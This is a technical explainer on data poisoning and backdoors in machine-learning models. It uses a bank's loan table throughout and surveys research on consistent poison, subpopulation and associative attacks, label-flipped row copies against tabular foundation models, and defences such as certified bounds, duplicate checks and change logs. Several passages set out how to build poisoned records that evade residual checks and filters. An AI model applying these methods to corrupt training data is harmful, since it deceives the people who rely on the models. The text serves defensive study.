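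Even when most records are clean, finding the right model can take too much computation. According to *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (2010), methods that tolerate a large share of bad records typically need computation that grows exponentially with the number of columns. Faster methods have weaker guarantees. *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (2020) proves that its algorithm tolerates somewhat more than 19% bad records if the features are normally distributed. It reports proven limits of about 1.7% and 0.01% for two earlier methods.

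Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, study an attacker who can replace any share $\varepsilon$ of the records. Their fast algorithm keeps the typical error in its predictions below a constant times

$$\sigma\sqrt{\kappa\,\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The condition number $\kappa$ compares the directions in which the features vary most and least. The guarantee holds only if $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $1/\kappa$, which is a severe restriction when two columns contain nearly the same information. Two standardised columns with a correlation of 0.98, as the loan amount and the monthly payment might have, give variances of 1.98 and 0.02 and a $\kappa$ of 99. The algorithm then tolerates a contamination rate on the order of 1%.

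Adil and colleagues also give evidence, though not a full proof, that other fast algorithms can't avoid such a restriction without many more records. Slower algorithms can, but the number of records they need grows roughly with the square of the number of columns.

All these results for fast algorithms assume normally distributed features, and Adil and colleagues note that some assumption about the features is unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the loans come from one town and the model has a separate coefficient for that town. An attacker who can replace 1% of the table can replace every one of those loans, and then no method can recover the coefficient from the remaining records.

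### A majority in one part of the table

The attacker may need to inject far less than 1% of the records. Suppose the cell with five genuine and ten injected records represents a small town in a table of 10,000 loans. The injected records make up 0.1% of the table but 67% of the town's records. If the model has a separate coefficient for the town, its prediction there depends on those 15 records alone, so clean records elsewhere don't correct it.

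Robust methods can make this worse. The median of a cell resists outliers better than the average, but here the median is 1, so the injected records have a residual of 0 and the genuine ones a residual of 1. With the average, the residuals are 0.36 for the injected records and 0.71 for the genuine ones.

Even a perfect version of TRIM would discard the town's genuine records and keep the injected ones. If it has to discard ten records, it can make the town consistent by discarding the ten injected ones. But discarding the five genuine ones makes the town equally consistent and leaves five removals for the largest residuals elsewhere, which gives a lower loss. This doesn't contradict the bound of Jagielski and colleagues, which exempts ten genuine records in this case, because the town has only five.

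The injected records would distort a simpler model less. Without a column for the town, it would predict these loans from similar loans elsewhere, so the injected records would stand out if the town is like other places. If the town really is different, the model would flag its genuine loans.

Most of the theory assumes one contamination rate for the whole table. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) allows each record to have its own rate, and its results require only approximate upper limits on those rates. A bank could estimate these limits from the past reliability of its sources. The five genuine loans could then count for more than the ten injected ones if the injected loans came from a broker with a history of unreliable data and the genuine ones came from the bank's own branch.

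## Poisoned records that agree with the rest of the table

In the small town with five genuine and ten injected loans, the genuine loans had the larger residuals because they disagreed with the injected ones. If the attacker had supplied every loan from the town, none would have disagreed, and every residual would have looked ordinary. Such loans are *consistent poison*, meaning poisoned records that agree with the rules and patterns a check tests.

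### Changes that leave every residual the same

In least squares, the residuals are $r=(I-H)y$. The matrix $H$ leaves any combination of the feature columns as it is, so $HX=X$. Suppose an attacker adds $Xc$ to the targets, where $c$ is a list of numbers with one entry per coefficient. The residuals become

$$(I-H)(y+Xc)=(I-H)y+(X-HX)c=r$$

and the coefficients become $\hat\beta+c$. For example, the attacker could add 100 euros to the recorded loss on each loan for every year of its term. The model then learns that each extra year costs the bank another 100 euros, and every residual is exactly what it was before.

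Out-of-sample predictions don't expose the attack. A model fitted to any four fifths of the table also has coefficients that are off by $c$, so its predictions for the remaining fifth move by as much as the recorded values do. Leave-one-out residuals fail for the same reason, as does TRIM if it uses no penalty on large coefficients. $R^2$ does change, because it depends on how widely the recorded values vary, but nobody knows what it would have been without the attack.

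This attack requires control over every target. An attacker who can alter only some of the records needs a $c$ for which $Xc$ is zero in all the others, which means a feature, or a combination of features, that is zero in every untouched record. For example, suppose a table of loans has a column that is 1 for loans from a new bank branch and 0 for all others. All 40 loans from the branch come from a dishonest manager, who has raised each recorded loss by 500 euros. The branch's coefficient rises by 500, and the residuals stay the same. If the manager had altered only one of the 40 loans, up to 97.5% of the error would have remained in that loan's residual.

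A single genuine loan from the branch would break the pattern. If we ignore the other columns, the coefficient would then rise by about 488. The false records' residuals would shift by only 12, while the genuine loan's would shift by 488 in the other direction. The check would flag the genuine loan instead of the false records, but someone who looked up its contract would find the loan correct and have reason to examine the others.

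Sometimes the untouched records cover a combination of features only weakly. The standardised loan amount and monthly payment have a correlation of 0.98, so they typically differ by only about 0.2. Raising one coefficient by 1 and lowering the other by 1 therefore changes the prediction for a typical loan by only about 0.2. The change is much larger for the few loans whose two values are far apart, such as very long loans. If an attacker supplies most of those loans, the rest of the table does little to constrain the two coefficients.

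Decision trees and neural networks have no matrix $H$, but they can fail in the same way. If a tree gives the new branch its own leaf, that leaf predicts the average of the 40 false values.

### Two histories of the same table

The new branch's losses could be high because it lends to riskier customers and really loses 500 euros more per loan, or because the manager added 500 euros to each ordinary loss. Both explanations can produce exactly the same table. A test that uses only the table then has the same input in both cases and must give the same answer. If it raises an alarm in 80% of the forged cases, it also raises one in 80% of the honest cases.

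This identification argument applies to any test, however sophisticated. It also extends to histories that produce *nearly* the same tables. Let $P(A)$ be the probability that the honest history produces a table in some set $A$, and $Q(A)$ the probability for the forged history. Every test then satisfies

$$\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\max_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

If the right-hand side is 0.05, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest tables can catch at most 6% of forged ones.

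The forgery can be discovered, but only with information from outside the table. The bank may believe that branches never differ by more than 100 euros per loan, which would make a difference of 500 euros suspicious. But that belief is an assumption about the new branch, which may really be unusual. The contracts and payments would show whether the records are forged.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor's trigger from a natural feature. In a loan table, for example, a backdoor might consist of loans with amounts ending in 37, all labelled "no default". The same pattern could arise innocently if the bank had a special loan scheme for its own staff, who rarely default, and the scheme's fees made every amount end in 37.

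They support this with experiments on photographs. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a large image collection without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". In another, they used unaltered training data, and adding a tennis ball to a picture still made the classifier predict "tennis ball", so an ordinary feature of the data already worked as a backdoor.

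If the claim is right, every defence depends on an assumption, and an attacker can look for a way to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | The attacker knows the defence and makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
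| Poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The poisoned examples have suitable features and correct labels |
| Features with more examples than the attacker can alter are enough for good predictions | Important features are rare |

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example with it greatly changes the predictions for other examples that have it. The paper argues that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and there would be no reason to flag the weaker one instead. This assumption would be of limited use to a bank, because the strongest feature in a loan table may well be genuine, such as missed payments.

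Unlike images, which have almost no formally known structure, a table may have exact rules, such as the payment formula. Checking records against these rules excludes only the forgeries that break them.

### Poison that passes five filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, measured how much damage poisoned records can do when an attacker designs them to pass common filters. Their best-known result is for spam detection in emails from the energy company Enron. The training data had 4,137 emails, described by 5,116 word counts, and the model was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a straight boundary. They added 3% of poisoned emails, or about 124. Then they applied five filters, one at a time, each of which removed the 5% of each class that looked most suspicious by one of these measures:

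- distance from the average of the class
- distance from that average along the line between the two class averages
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the main directions in which the data varies
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

Without poison, the model misclassified 3% of the test emails. The strongest attack raised this to about 24%, even with the filter that worked best against it.

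The attack succeeded partly because the poisoned emails were close together, and a model reduces its total loss more by fitting a cluster than by fitting one odd record. The attacker deliberately made the emails mask one another. Koh and colleagues point out that anomaly detectors are well suited to errors that arise independently, while an attacker can coordinate all the poisoned records.

The loss filter is the nearest equivalent to a residual check, although its model was trained on the records it checks. The filter held an older attack that didn't account for it to an error of 10.0%, but an improved version that did reached 23.7%. The filter also reduced the damage significantly when the defender trained the model in a way the attacker hadn't expected, with a different loss function or only one pass through the data. The same changes made little difference with the other filters in place.

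An attacker who wants to pass a residual check needs to know the model behind it fairly well. A bank might benefit from keeping that model secret, but Koh and colleagues advise against relying on this. They assume the attacker knows the training procedure, the clean training data and even the test data, and suggest an uncertain attacker could stay further inside the filter's limit.

Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish, but had no appreciable effect on handwritten ones and sevens. An attack that added real examples with flipped labels was much weaker than attacks that could choose both the features and the labels. All of these experiments used text or images, where an attacker has hundreds or thousands of features to adjust. A filter that used more than word counts might have done better, because the poisoned counts needn't correspond to any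 sentence a person would write.

### Errors confined to one group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attacks on single groups that the NIST taxonomy now includes. The attacker can add records but not alter existing ones, and knows neither the training data nor the fitted model, but has a separate sample from the same source. Unlike a backdoor, the attack doesn't require changing any records after training, because the model applies the false pattern it has learned to every member of the group.

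Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on images, text and UCI Adult, a table of US census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the most striking result, adding 126 pictures caused the model to misclassify 74% of one group in the CIFAR-10 image collection, while its accuracy on the other pictures stayed about the same. They also ran TRIM, SEVER and two backdoor detectors against the attack and reported limitations in all of them.

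They prove, under certain assumptions, that no defence can work for models that base each prediction on nearby records, such as nearest neighbours. As in the small town, the attacker only has to outnumber the genuine records in or near the group.

A later study of the census table, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), attacked 4,338 groups, each defined by particular values of some categorical columns. For 1,602 of them, or 37%, the model trained on clean data already did what the attacker wanted, so the attack needed no poison. Counting those groups as successes would make the attack look stronger than it is. Because such groups exist, a bank that finds its model consistently predicts badly for one group can't conclude that somebody poisoned the data.

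### Altered associations between columns

Statistics of single columns, such as the share of loans in default, can stay exactly the same while the relationship between two columns changes. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 loans came through a broker, and 4% of all loans defaulted whether or not a broker was involved. The broker's accomplice at the bank changes 60 of the broker's defaults to "no default" and labels 60 repaid loans from other customers as defaults:

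| Loans | Defaults before | Defaults after | Default rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 from the broker | 80 | 20 | 1% |
| 8,000 others | 320 | 380 | 4.75% |
| All 10,000 | 400 | 400 | 4% |

A model trained on the altered table learns that the broker's clients are unusually safe. It gives the 60 hidden defaults a residual of 0.01. The 60 invented defaults have a residual of about 0.95, but so do the 320 genuine defaults among the other loans. The broker's 20 remaining defaults, all real, have the highest residuals in the table, at 0.99.

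Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, studied this kind of change. For two yes-or-no features, the attack moves the joint probabilities as follows:

$$P_{00}+\varepsilon\qquad P_{01}-\varepsilon\qquad P_{10}-\varepsilon\qquad P_{11}+\varepsilon$$

where $P_{01}$, for example, is the share of records with "no" for the first feature and "yes" for the second. The $\varepsilon$ terms cancel when one adds up the shares for either feature, so each feature is as common as before. If the two features were independent, their correlation changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$. In the loan example, $\varepsilon$ is −0.006 and the correlation goes from 0 to −0.08.

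Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on image generators trained on photographs of faces and food, not on tables. The generated pictures showed the altered associations, but each targeted feature appeared about as often as before, and the measured image quality stayed about the same.

Comparing the table's joint frequencies with the true ones could detect the change. Mohus and colleagues consider this impractical, because the attacker can choose any pair of features, including ones that nobody has labelled, and the number of pairs grows quickly. This is less of an obstacle in a table, because a computer can compare all 780 pairs of 40 columns in moments. It is harder to know the true frequencies, since a broker may really have safer clients. An attacker could also change an association among three columns without changing the frequencies of any pair, and 40 columns have 9,880 triples.

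### A residual check with a clean model

A detector can still miss careful poisoning when its checking model has learned only from clean data. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports such a failure. The paper studies world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment. Here, the model predicts a simulated robot's next state from its current state and action. It first learned from a million clean examples, and the attacker then altered up to 10% of the 5,000 examples used to update it. The detector added up the residuals from the original model, trained only on clean data, along each sequence of movements.

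| Task | Poisoning | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | Aggressive | 0.864 | 40% |
| Pushing an object | Stealthy | 0.509 | 8% |
| Walking | Stealthy | 0.520 | 10% |

The detector had 40% recall with a 6% false-positive rate. On the walking task, its false-positive rate was 10%, and it flagged poisoned data no more often than clean data.

Stealthily poisoned records had residuals close to the clean model's usual prediction error. Using a clean model removes masking, but a residual check still can't detect changes no larger than that error.

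Stealthier poisoning generally did less damage. In the stealthy setting, the average score fell by 4% to 25% across twelve tasks. On the pushing task it fell by 8%, and altering the same number of examples at random lowered it more, although the results varied widely between runs. The damage was easier to see after the update, when the model's relative prediction error on new movements in the pushing task was 0.171, compared with 0.080 for the clean model. Comparing predictions with fresh observations would have revealed the problem, but only once the model was in use.

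Hu and colleagues also tried TRIM on the walking task, where the attack did more damage with TRIM than without it. They suspect that TRIM discarded clean examples instead of the poisoned ones. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's design and starting parameters, and all the tasks were simulated control problems, so the figures don't apply to business tables.

### What the attacker can change

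Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used two tables of network traffic, CICIDS2017 and N-BaIoT, to compare attackers with different powers. Two of their models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, are tabular foundation models. These are pretrained models that predict a row's label by reading labelled rows as input, without training on them. The third, XGBoost, builds boosted trees in the usual way. Each model received 2,000 labelled rows, half harmless traffic and half attacks. The table shows averages over five trials on CICIDS2017:

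| What the attacker controls | Result | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, at a poison rate of 20% | Accuracy | 98.9% | 88.2% | clean rows only |
| Features and labels of 10 rows | Marked attacks that pass as harmless | 95.9% | 99.7% | clean rows only |
| Choice of 20% of the rows, all genuine and correctly labelled | Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Features of the row to be predicted | Largest gain in changed predictions over random noise, in percentage points | 38.0 | 35.1 | 38.5 |

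The 10 rows in the second experiment carried a backdoor trigger and the label "harmless", and the model usually classified later attacks with the same trigger as harmless. At a poison rate of 20%, it classified all such attacks as harmless, and its accuracy on ordinary traffic was still above 99.8%. Flipping labels without a trigger gave the attacker far less control.

In the first two experiments, Nassiri and colleagues used XGBoost as a control and trained it without the poisoned rows, so its 99.8% accuracy and complete resistance to the backdoor don't show that boosted trees are safer. They cite earlier work in which Pleiter and colleagues planted strong backdoors in XGBoost.

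The backdoor experiment shows how few rows an attack needs if nobody checks them, but it too provides little evidence about poisoned records that agree with the rest of the table. The strong trigger set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above their average, which a simple range check would catch. Nassiri and colleagues also built weaker triggers but didn't run a detector against any of them.

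The third attacker's rows are the most consistent with the rest of the table, because every row is genuine and correctly labelled. No check of individual records could find anything wrong. The attacker favoured rows that closely resembled the opposite class, hoping to confuse the models near the class boundary. The attack did no systematic harm on either table, even on the 10% of test rows closest to the other class. Nassiri and colleagues caution that they tried only one way of selecting rows, and that both tables were very easy for their models.

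Only the fourth attack targets all three models on equal terms, and XGBoost did no better against it than the foundation models. This attack isn't poisoning, because it doesn't change the labelled rows. It could change features without following the rules of network traffic, so some of the altered rows may describe connections that can't exist.

### How much damage accepted records can do

The attacker who could use only genuine rows achieved nothing, which suggests that a filter can be useful even if it can't recognise poisoned records. It may force attackers to make those records so ordinary that they do little harm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang derive a limit on that harm in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017).

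Suppose a table has $n$ clean records, and an attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones. The defender discards every record outside an accepted set $\mathcal F$, then fits the model $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss on the rest. Only poisoned records inside $\mathcal F$ have any effect. Let $\theta$ be any other model of the same kind. The limit follows in three steps:

1. The total loss of $\hat\theta$ on the clean records is at most its total loss on the clean and poisoned records together, because losses are never negative.
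2. That combined loss is at most the combined loss of $\theta$, because $\hat\theta$ has the lowest one possible.
3. Under $\theta$, no poisoned record can have a higher loss than the worst record in $\mathcal F$.

Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one record. This holds for every $\theta$, so the defender can search for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Suppose a model trained on clean loans has an average loss of 0.10, and the worst record that the filter accepts has a loss of 3. With 3% of poison, the average loss on the clean loans can't exceed 0.10 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.19. If the filter accepted records with a loss of 30, the limit would be 1.00.

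A residual check can provide this protection directly if its model and cut-off come from clean data. It rejects every record with a loss above the cut-off $\tau$, so using the checking model as $\theta$ limits the increase in average loss to $\varepsilon\tau$. This limit holds even if the check flags no poisoned records.

The derivation assumes that the attacker can add records but can't alter clean ones. It also assumes that the filter discards few clean records that matter, because the inequality treats all clean records as part of the training data. For the result to apply to new data, the average loss on new records must also be close to that on the clean training records, so the table has to be large and the new records have to come from the same source.

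Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the limit for linear classifiers whose loss is at least 1 on every misclassified record, so a limit on the average loss also limits the error rate. They began with a filter that uses the true average of each class and discards records too far from it. Even with 30% poison, the error could not exceed about 7% on the handwritten ones and sevens and 10% on the dogs and fish, as long as the assumptions held. None of the attacks they ran raised it above 4%.

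In practice, defenders don't know the true averages. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, the guarantee still held with up to 5% poison. At 30%, an attack shifted the filter and drove the error on the ones and sevens to 40%. Most of the protection therefore came from information the attacker couldn't influence.

The attack's success also depended on the data. On film reviews, an attack that added 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant word counts, which give an attacker many ways to make poisoned records that the filter accepts. A loan table with ten columns probably gives fewer, but if the bank turns every town, employer and branch into its own column, the table begins to resemble the review data.

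Later experiments by Koh and colleagues give some idea of how much weaker an attack becomes when it has to pass one more filter. With 1% poison, adding the filter that measures distance along the line between the class averages lowered the error from 8% to 5% on the dogs and fish dataset, and from 4% to about the level without an attack on the ones and sevens dataset.

A limit on the average loss does little to protect small groups. If an attack raises the loss on every loan from a town by 3, and the town accounts for 0.1% of the table, the average rises by only 0.003. The limit doesn't cover the bank's new branch at all, because it applies to the loss on clean records and all 40 of the branch's loans came from the dishonest manager.

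## Checks that use evidence beyond residuals

The new branch's 40 false loans have ordinary residuals, and if branches can really differ by 500 euros per loan, nothing else in the table distinguishes them from genuine ones. To find them, the bank needs evidence beyond the values in each record, such as who entered the record, what other systems contain about the same loan, or how the model changes when the record is left out. Without that evidence, the bank can still train its model so that a few false records can't determine a prediction.

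### Copies of the row to be predicted

Suppose a bank employee wants a loan that the model would refuse. The employee copies the application into the table of past loans, gives it the label "no default" and then applies. Alparslan tested this kind of attack on 30 public tables with two classes and numeric columns. The models had at most 2,400 labelled rows per table to learn from. For each target row, Alparslan replaced between one and five randomly chosen rows with exact copies of the target that had the wrong label. The table shows how many of the correct predictions became wrong:

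| Model | One copy | Three copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN | 65% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 98.7% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 52% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% | 5% | 9% |

To check whether the false label caused the damage, or whether any copy of the target would have done so, Alparslan repeated every attack with correctly labelled copies. These flipped only one correct prediction in the whole experiment, so the false label was the cause. When TabICL and TabPFN had got a prediction wrong, adding one correctly labelled copy corrected it about four times in five. On the other test rows, the AUROC of these two models changed by at most 0.001 on average, so a bank that monitors only overall performance would miss the attack.

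The random forest's result follows almost directly from its design. Each tree learns from a bootstrap sample, which includes any given row about 63% of the time, and grows until every leaf contains only one class. A tree whose sample includes the copy gives the target the copy's label, so about 63 of 100 trees vote for the wrong class. A logistic regression has few coefficients, and one row among hundreds or thousands barely changes them. The percentages don't rank the models in general, because Alparslan chose tables on which TabICL and TabPFN do well.

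A residual check would probably give a single copy a high score, since its label contradicts what the model predicts without it. But two copies can mask each other. When the check leaves one out, the other stays in the table and, about 65% of the time, flips TabPFN's prediction to match the left-out copy's label.

Alparslan proposes a simple defence: before every prediction, search the labelled rows for any with exactly the same features as the row being predicted. This finds all the planted copies and needs neither a model nor a threshold. On unaltered tables, it raised an alarm for 2% of the test rows on average and for fewer than 1% on 26 of the 30 tables. The other four tables have many natural duplicates. The alarm rate was 29.3% on mammography results, 18.7% on wines and 9.1% on emails.

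Every alarm on the mammography table involved duplicates with both labels, so even copies with conflicting labels don't prove an attack. Natural duplicates also give some protection. If the table already contained a genuine copy of the target with the correct label, one false copy never flipped the prediction of TabICL or TabPFN. A bank with thousands of identical standard loans would get constant alarms, but a single false copy would also have the least effect there.

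The employee could escape the check by changing the amount in the copy by one euro. Alparslan acknowledges this but did not test how well near-copies work. In a random forest, near-copies probably work almost as well as exact ones, because trees usually split midway between two neighbouring values, which would leave the target on the copy's side of the split. The bank could search for similar rows instead of identical ones, but it would need a similarity threshold and would get more false alarms.

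Alparslan deliberately chose the conspicuous attack to show that anyone who can write to the table can steer individual predictions. The attack uses exact copies because no row can be closer to the target in its features. The duplicate check's perfect results therefore apply only to attackers who don't try to hide.

A model that the bank retrains once a year learns only from rows that exist on training day. TabICL and TabPFN can read the current table at each prediction, so a false row takes effect immediately, and the employee can delete it a minute later, leaving nothing for an inspection to find the next morning. The duplicate check therefore has to run before every prediction. Creation times would also help, since a past loan that first appeared in the table on the same day as an identical application is worth a closer look.

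### Verified records

Loan D, which has no borrower, need not resemble any application, so only documents outside the table can expose it. A bank can't check those documents for every record, but it can verify some records and use them as a *clean reference set* to compare with the rest.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for images, reports that published defences of this type assume that anywhere from 100 examples to a fifth of the training data has been verified. It also cites an earlier test in which one poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than a random baseline. In the same research, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures when the attacker had altered the image slightly and left the label alone. Looking at a record therefore isn't enough to verify it. A loan officer, for example,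 could read every line of loan D and find nothing wrong.

An investigation thorough enough to confirm that some records are clean will sometimes confirm that others are false. SAGE uses both. For each unverified record $x$, it takes a weighted average of the verdicts on the verified ones:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}$$

$g_j$ is 1 if verified record $j$ is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, $s_j$ is its similarity to $x$, and $\tau$ controls how heavily the score favours the most similar records. Suppose $\tau$ is 10, two verified poisoned records have a similarity of 0.9 to $x$, and ten clean ones have a similarity of 0.5. The score is then 0.92, even though most of the verified records are clean. The method fits no parameters to the verified records, so it can work with very few of them.

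Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 with 500 of 50,000 images poisoned. Against three attacks that need no trigger, it found at least 480 of the poisoned images in every setting and discarded less than 2% of the training data, so at least 48% of the discarded images were poisoned. The class balance of the verified clean images mattered more than their number.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to tables. SAGE's similarity measure comes from a neural network that Han and colleagues trained on a separate collection of pictures. Pictures in different collections have a lot in common, but the columns of a loan table may have no counterpart in any other table. A bank would probably have to define similarity itself, perhaps using the branch, broker, employee and date of entry. Known false records also help mainly in finding others of the same kind, so ten known false loans from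 a broker are little help in finding a dishonest branch manager.

Checking a random sample needs no similarity measure. If the bank looks up the contracts and payments for 300 randomly chosen loans and all are genuine, it can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the loans in the table are false, because $0.99^{300}$ is 0.049. But 1% of 10,000 loans is 100, so this check could miss the 40 false loans that the manager of the new branch needed.

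Sampling by source works better against an attacker who controls one source. The 300 random loans have about a 70% chance of including any of the 40 from the new branch. If the table has 60 sources, checking one loan from each takes 60 checks and is certain to include the branch. All the branch's loans are false, so one check is enough to expose the manager. If only four of the 40 were false, one check of the branch's loans would have a 10% chance of finding a false one, and 20 checks would have about a 95% chance.

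### Other sources and change logs

Banks usually store the same facts in more than one system. This is how the four loans from the beginning might compare with the bank's payment ledger:

| Loan | In the loan table | In the payment ledger |
|---|---|---|
| A | Payment of 888.49, no default | 12 payments of 888.49 |
| B | Payment of 788.49, no default | 12 payments of 888.49 |
| C | Payment of 888.49, default | 12 payments of 888.49 |
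| D | 20,000 lent, no default | No payout and no payments |

The ledger settles all four cases. For loan B, it shows whether the amount or the payment was wrong, which the payment formula could not do. It would also expose the new branch's inflated losses if it records how much the bank recovered from each borrower.

Such a comparison is useful only to the extent that the two systems are independent. If software fills in the ledger from the loan table, or one person can write to both, their agreement is not evidence that a record is correct. Honest mistakes also cause mismatches. If each system has independent errors in 2% of its records, about 400 of 10,000 loans will differ. A missing payout should still stand out among 400 mistyped figures, but a loss that is 500 euros too high may not.

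Keeping false records out takes less work than finding them later. Alparslan reports that the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues recommends access controls, data validation and attestation of the data's origin and integrity to defend against targeted poisoning. The rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act include measures to prevent and detect attacks on training data and inputs. Alparslan applies the same principles to tables that a foundation model reads directly. People who don't record cases should have read-only access, and the bank should restrict who can change the software that selects the rows. These restrictions don't stop the branch manager, who needs write access to do the job.

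A change log shows how a record was edited after it was entered. The broker's accomplice, for example, changed 120 default labels while keeping the total number of defaults the same. A log would show 120 edits by one person, and a reviewer could check each one against the borrower's payments. But the new branch's losses were false when first entered, so its log would show only normal entries. The log must also be stored where the attacker can't alter it.

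If the model reads a live table, Alparslan recommends storing the rows used for each prediction and a record of where they came from. Otherwise, once the false copy is gone, nobody can reconstruct why the model approved the employee's loan. The log may also deter employees who know about it.

Even perfect documentation of a table doesn't prove that a developer trained the model on that table alone. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that writes a cryptographic record of every training step and replays some of the steps at random to check them. An outsider can then verify whether the training run used or omitted a particular piece of data, and whether it included undeclared updates. In a test on a language model with two billion parameters, the system lengthened training by at most 19%.

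A bank could use such a certificate to prove that it had removed loan D before retraining. The certificate doesn't cover whether the data is true, so a model trained on loan D would still receive a valid certificate if the bank had declared the record.

### Retraining without a group of records

Leaving out one record at a time fails when several false records support each other. Leaving out the whole group removes that support. In least squares, the residuals of a group $G$ under a model fitted to all the other records are

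$$(I-H_{GG})^{-1}r_G$$

where $r_G$ contains the group's ordinary residuals and $H_{GG}$ is the part of $H$ that links its members to one another. In the earlier straight-line example, leaving out one of the ten injected records raised its residual only from 1 to 1.1. Their combined leverage was 10/11, so leaving out all ten raises their residuals to 11, the full size of the error.

Choosing which group to remove is difficult because even a small table contains far too many possible groups to refit the model without each one. Grouping records by source makes the number manageable. If the records come from 60 branches and brokers, the bank can refit the model 60 times, leaving out one source each time, and check which predictions change.

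Suppose that in the small town with five genuine loans at 0 and ten injected ones at 1, the bank's own branch supplied the genuine loans and a broker supplied the injected ones. The average is 0.67. Leaving out the broker lowers it to 0, a change of 0.67, and leaving out the branch raises it to 1, a change of 0.33. The residuals pointed to the genuine loans, whereas this test points to the broker, but only because the broker supplied more loans. With ten genuine loans and five injected ones, leaving out the branch would cause the larger change.

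This test measures how much a prediction depends on one source, and an honest source can be influential because it is unusual. Without the 40 loans from the new branch, the model would predict the branch's losses from other branches, and the prediction would drop by about 500 euros whether the extra losses were real or forged. The result is therefore most useful for deciding where to send an auditor. If an attacker spreads false loans over several brokers, leaving out one broker at a time has the same weakness as leaving out one record at a time.

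### A theory of provable detection

A targeted attack succeeds only if it changes what the model predicts. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that this change also makes the attack detectable. Their theory covers attackers who alter existing records to plant a trigger, and requires a version of the table known to be clean. A bank could use their test to check whether anyone has tampered with a table since its last full audit.

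The test takes one record $x$ and calculates a conformal p-value for every possible label, once using the clean version of the table and once using the suspect version. A label is plausible in a version if its p-value there exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The test raises an alarm if no label is plausible in both, which means that

$$\max_y\,\min\big(p_{\text{clean}}(x,y),\;p_{\text{suspect}}(x,y)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

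Suppose that a loan application has a trigger, an amount ending in 37, and these p-values:

| Label | Clean version | Suspect version | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No default | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The largest value in the last column is 0.02, so a test with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 raises an alarm.

If both versions are clean, each makes the true label implausible with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Esfandiari and colleagues conclude that the probability of a false alarm is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or 9.75% for an $\varepsilon$ of 5%. This calculation treats the two versions as independent, although they share most of their records. Without that assumption, adding the two error probabilities gives a limit of 10%, which is only slightly higher.

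The guarantee against missed attacks is weaker than it sounds. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on a record if, roughly, the attacker's label is the only plausible one in the poisoned version and implausible in the clean version. No label is then plausible in both, so the guarantee follows largely from the definition. An attack can flip a prediction without meeting this definition, for example by making the attacker's label more plausible than the true one while both remain above the threshold. The test also has to examine a record with the trigger, so if the bank tests only applications with ordinary amounts, it may never see an alarm.

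In experiments on pictures of traffic signs, the attack nearly always worked when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and the test missed 1.4% of the pictures with the trigger. When only 0.01% was poisoned, the attack still worked 88% of the time, and the test missed 27%. The test raised almost no false alarms in either case.

All the experiments used images. The theory excludes numeric targets, such as the branch's losses, and attacks that add records, such as loan D.

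### Votes among models trained on separate parts

A bank can also limit the effect of false records without finding them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this by splitting the table into parts and training a separate model on each:

1. Calculate a number from the contents of each record with a fixed formula, called a hash function.
2. Use this number to assign the record to one of $k$ parts.
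3. Train one model on each part.
4. Let the models vote on every prediction.

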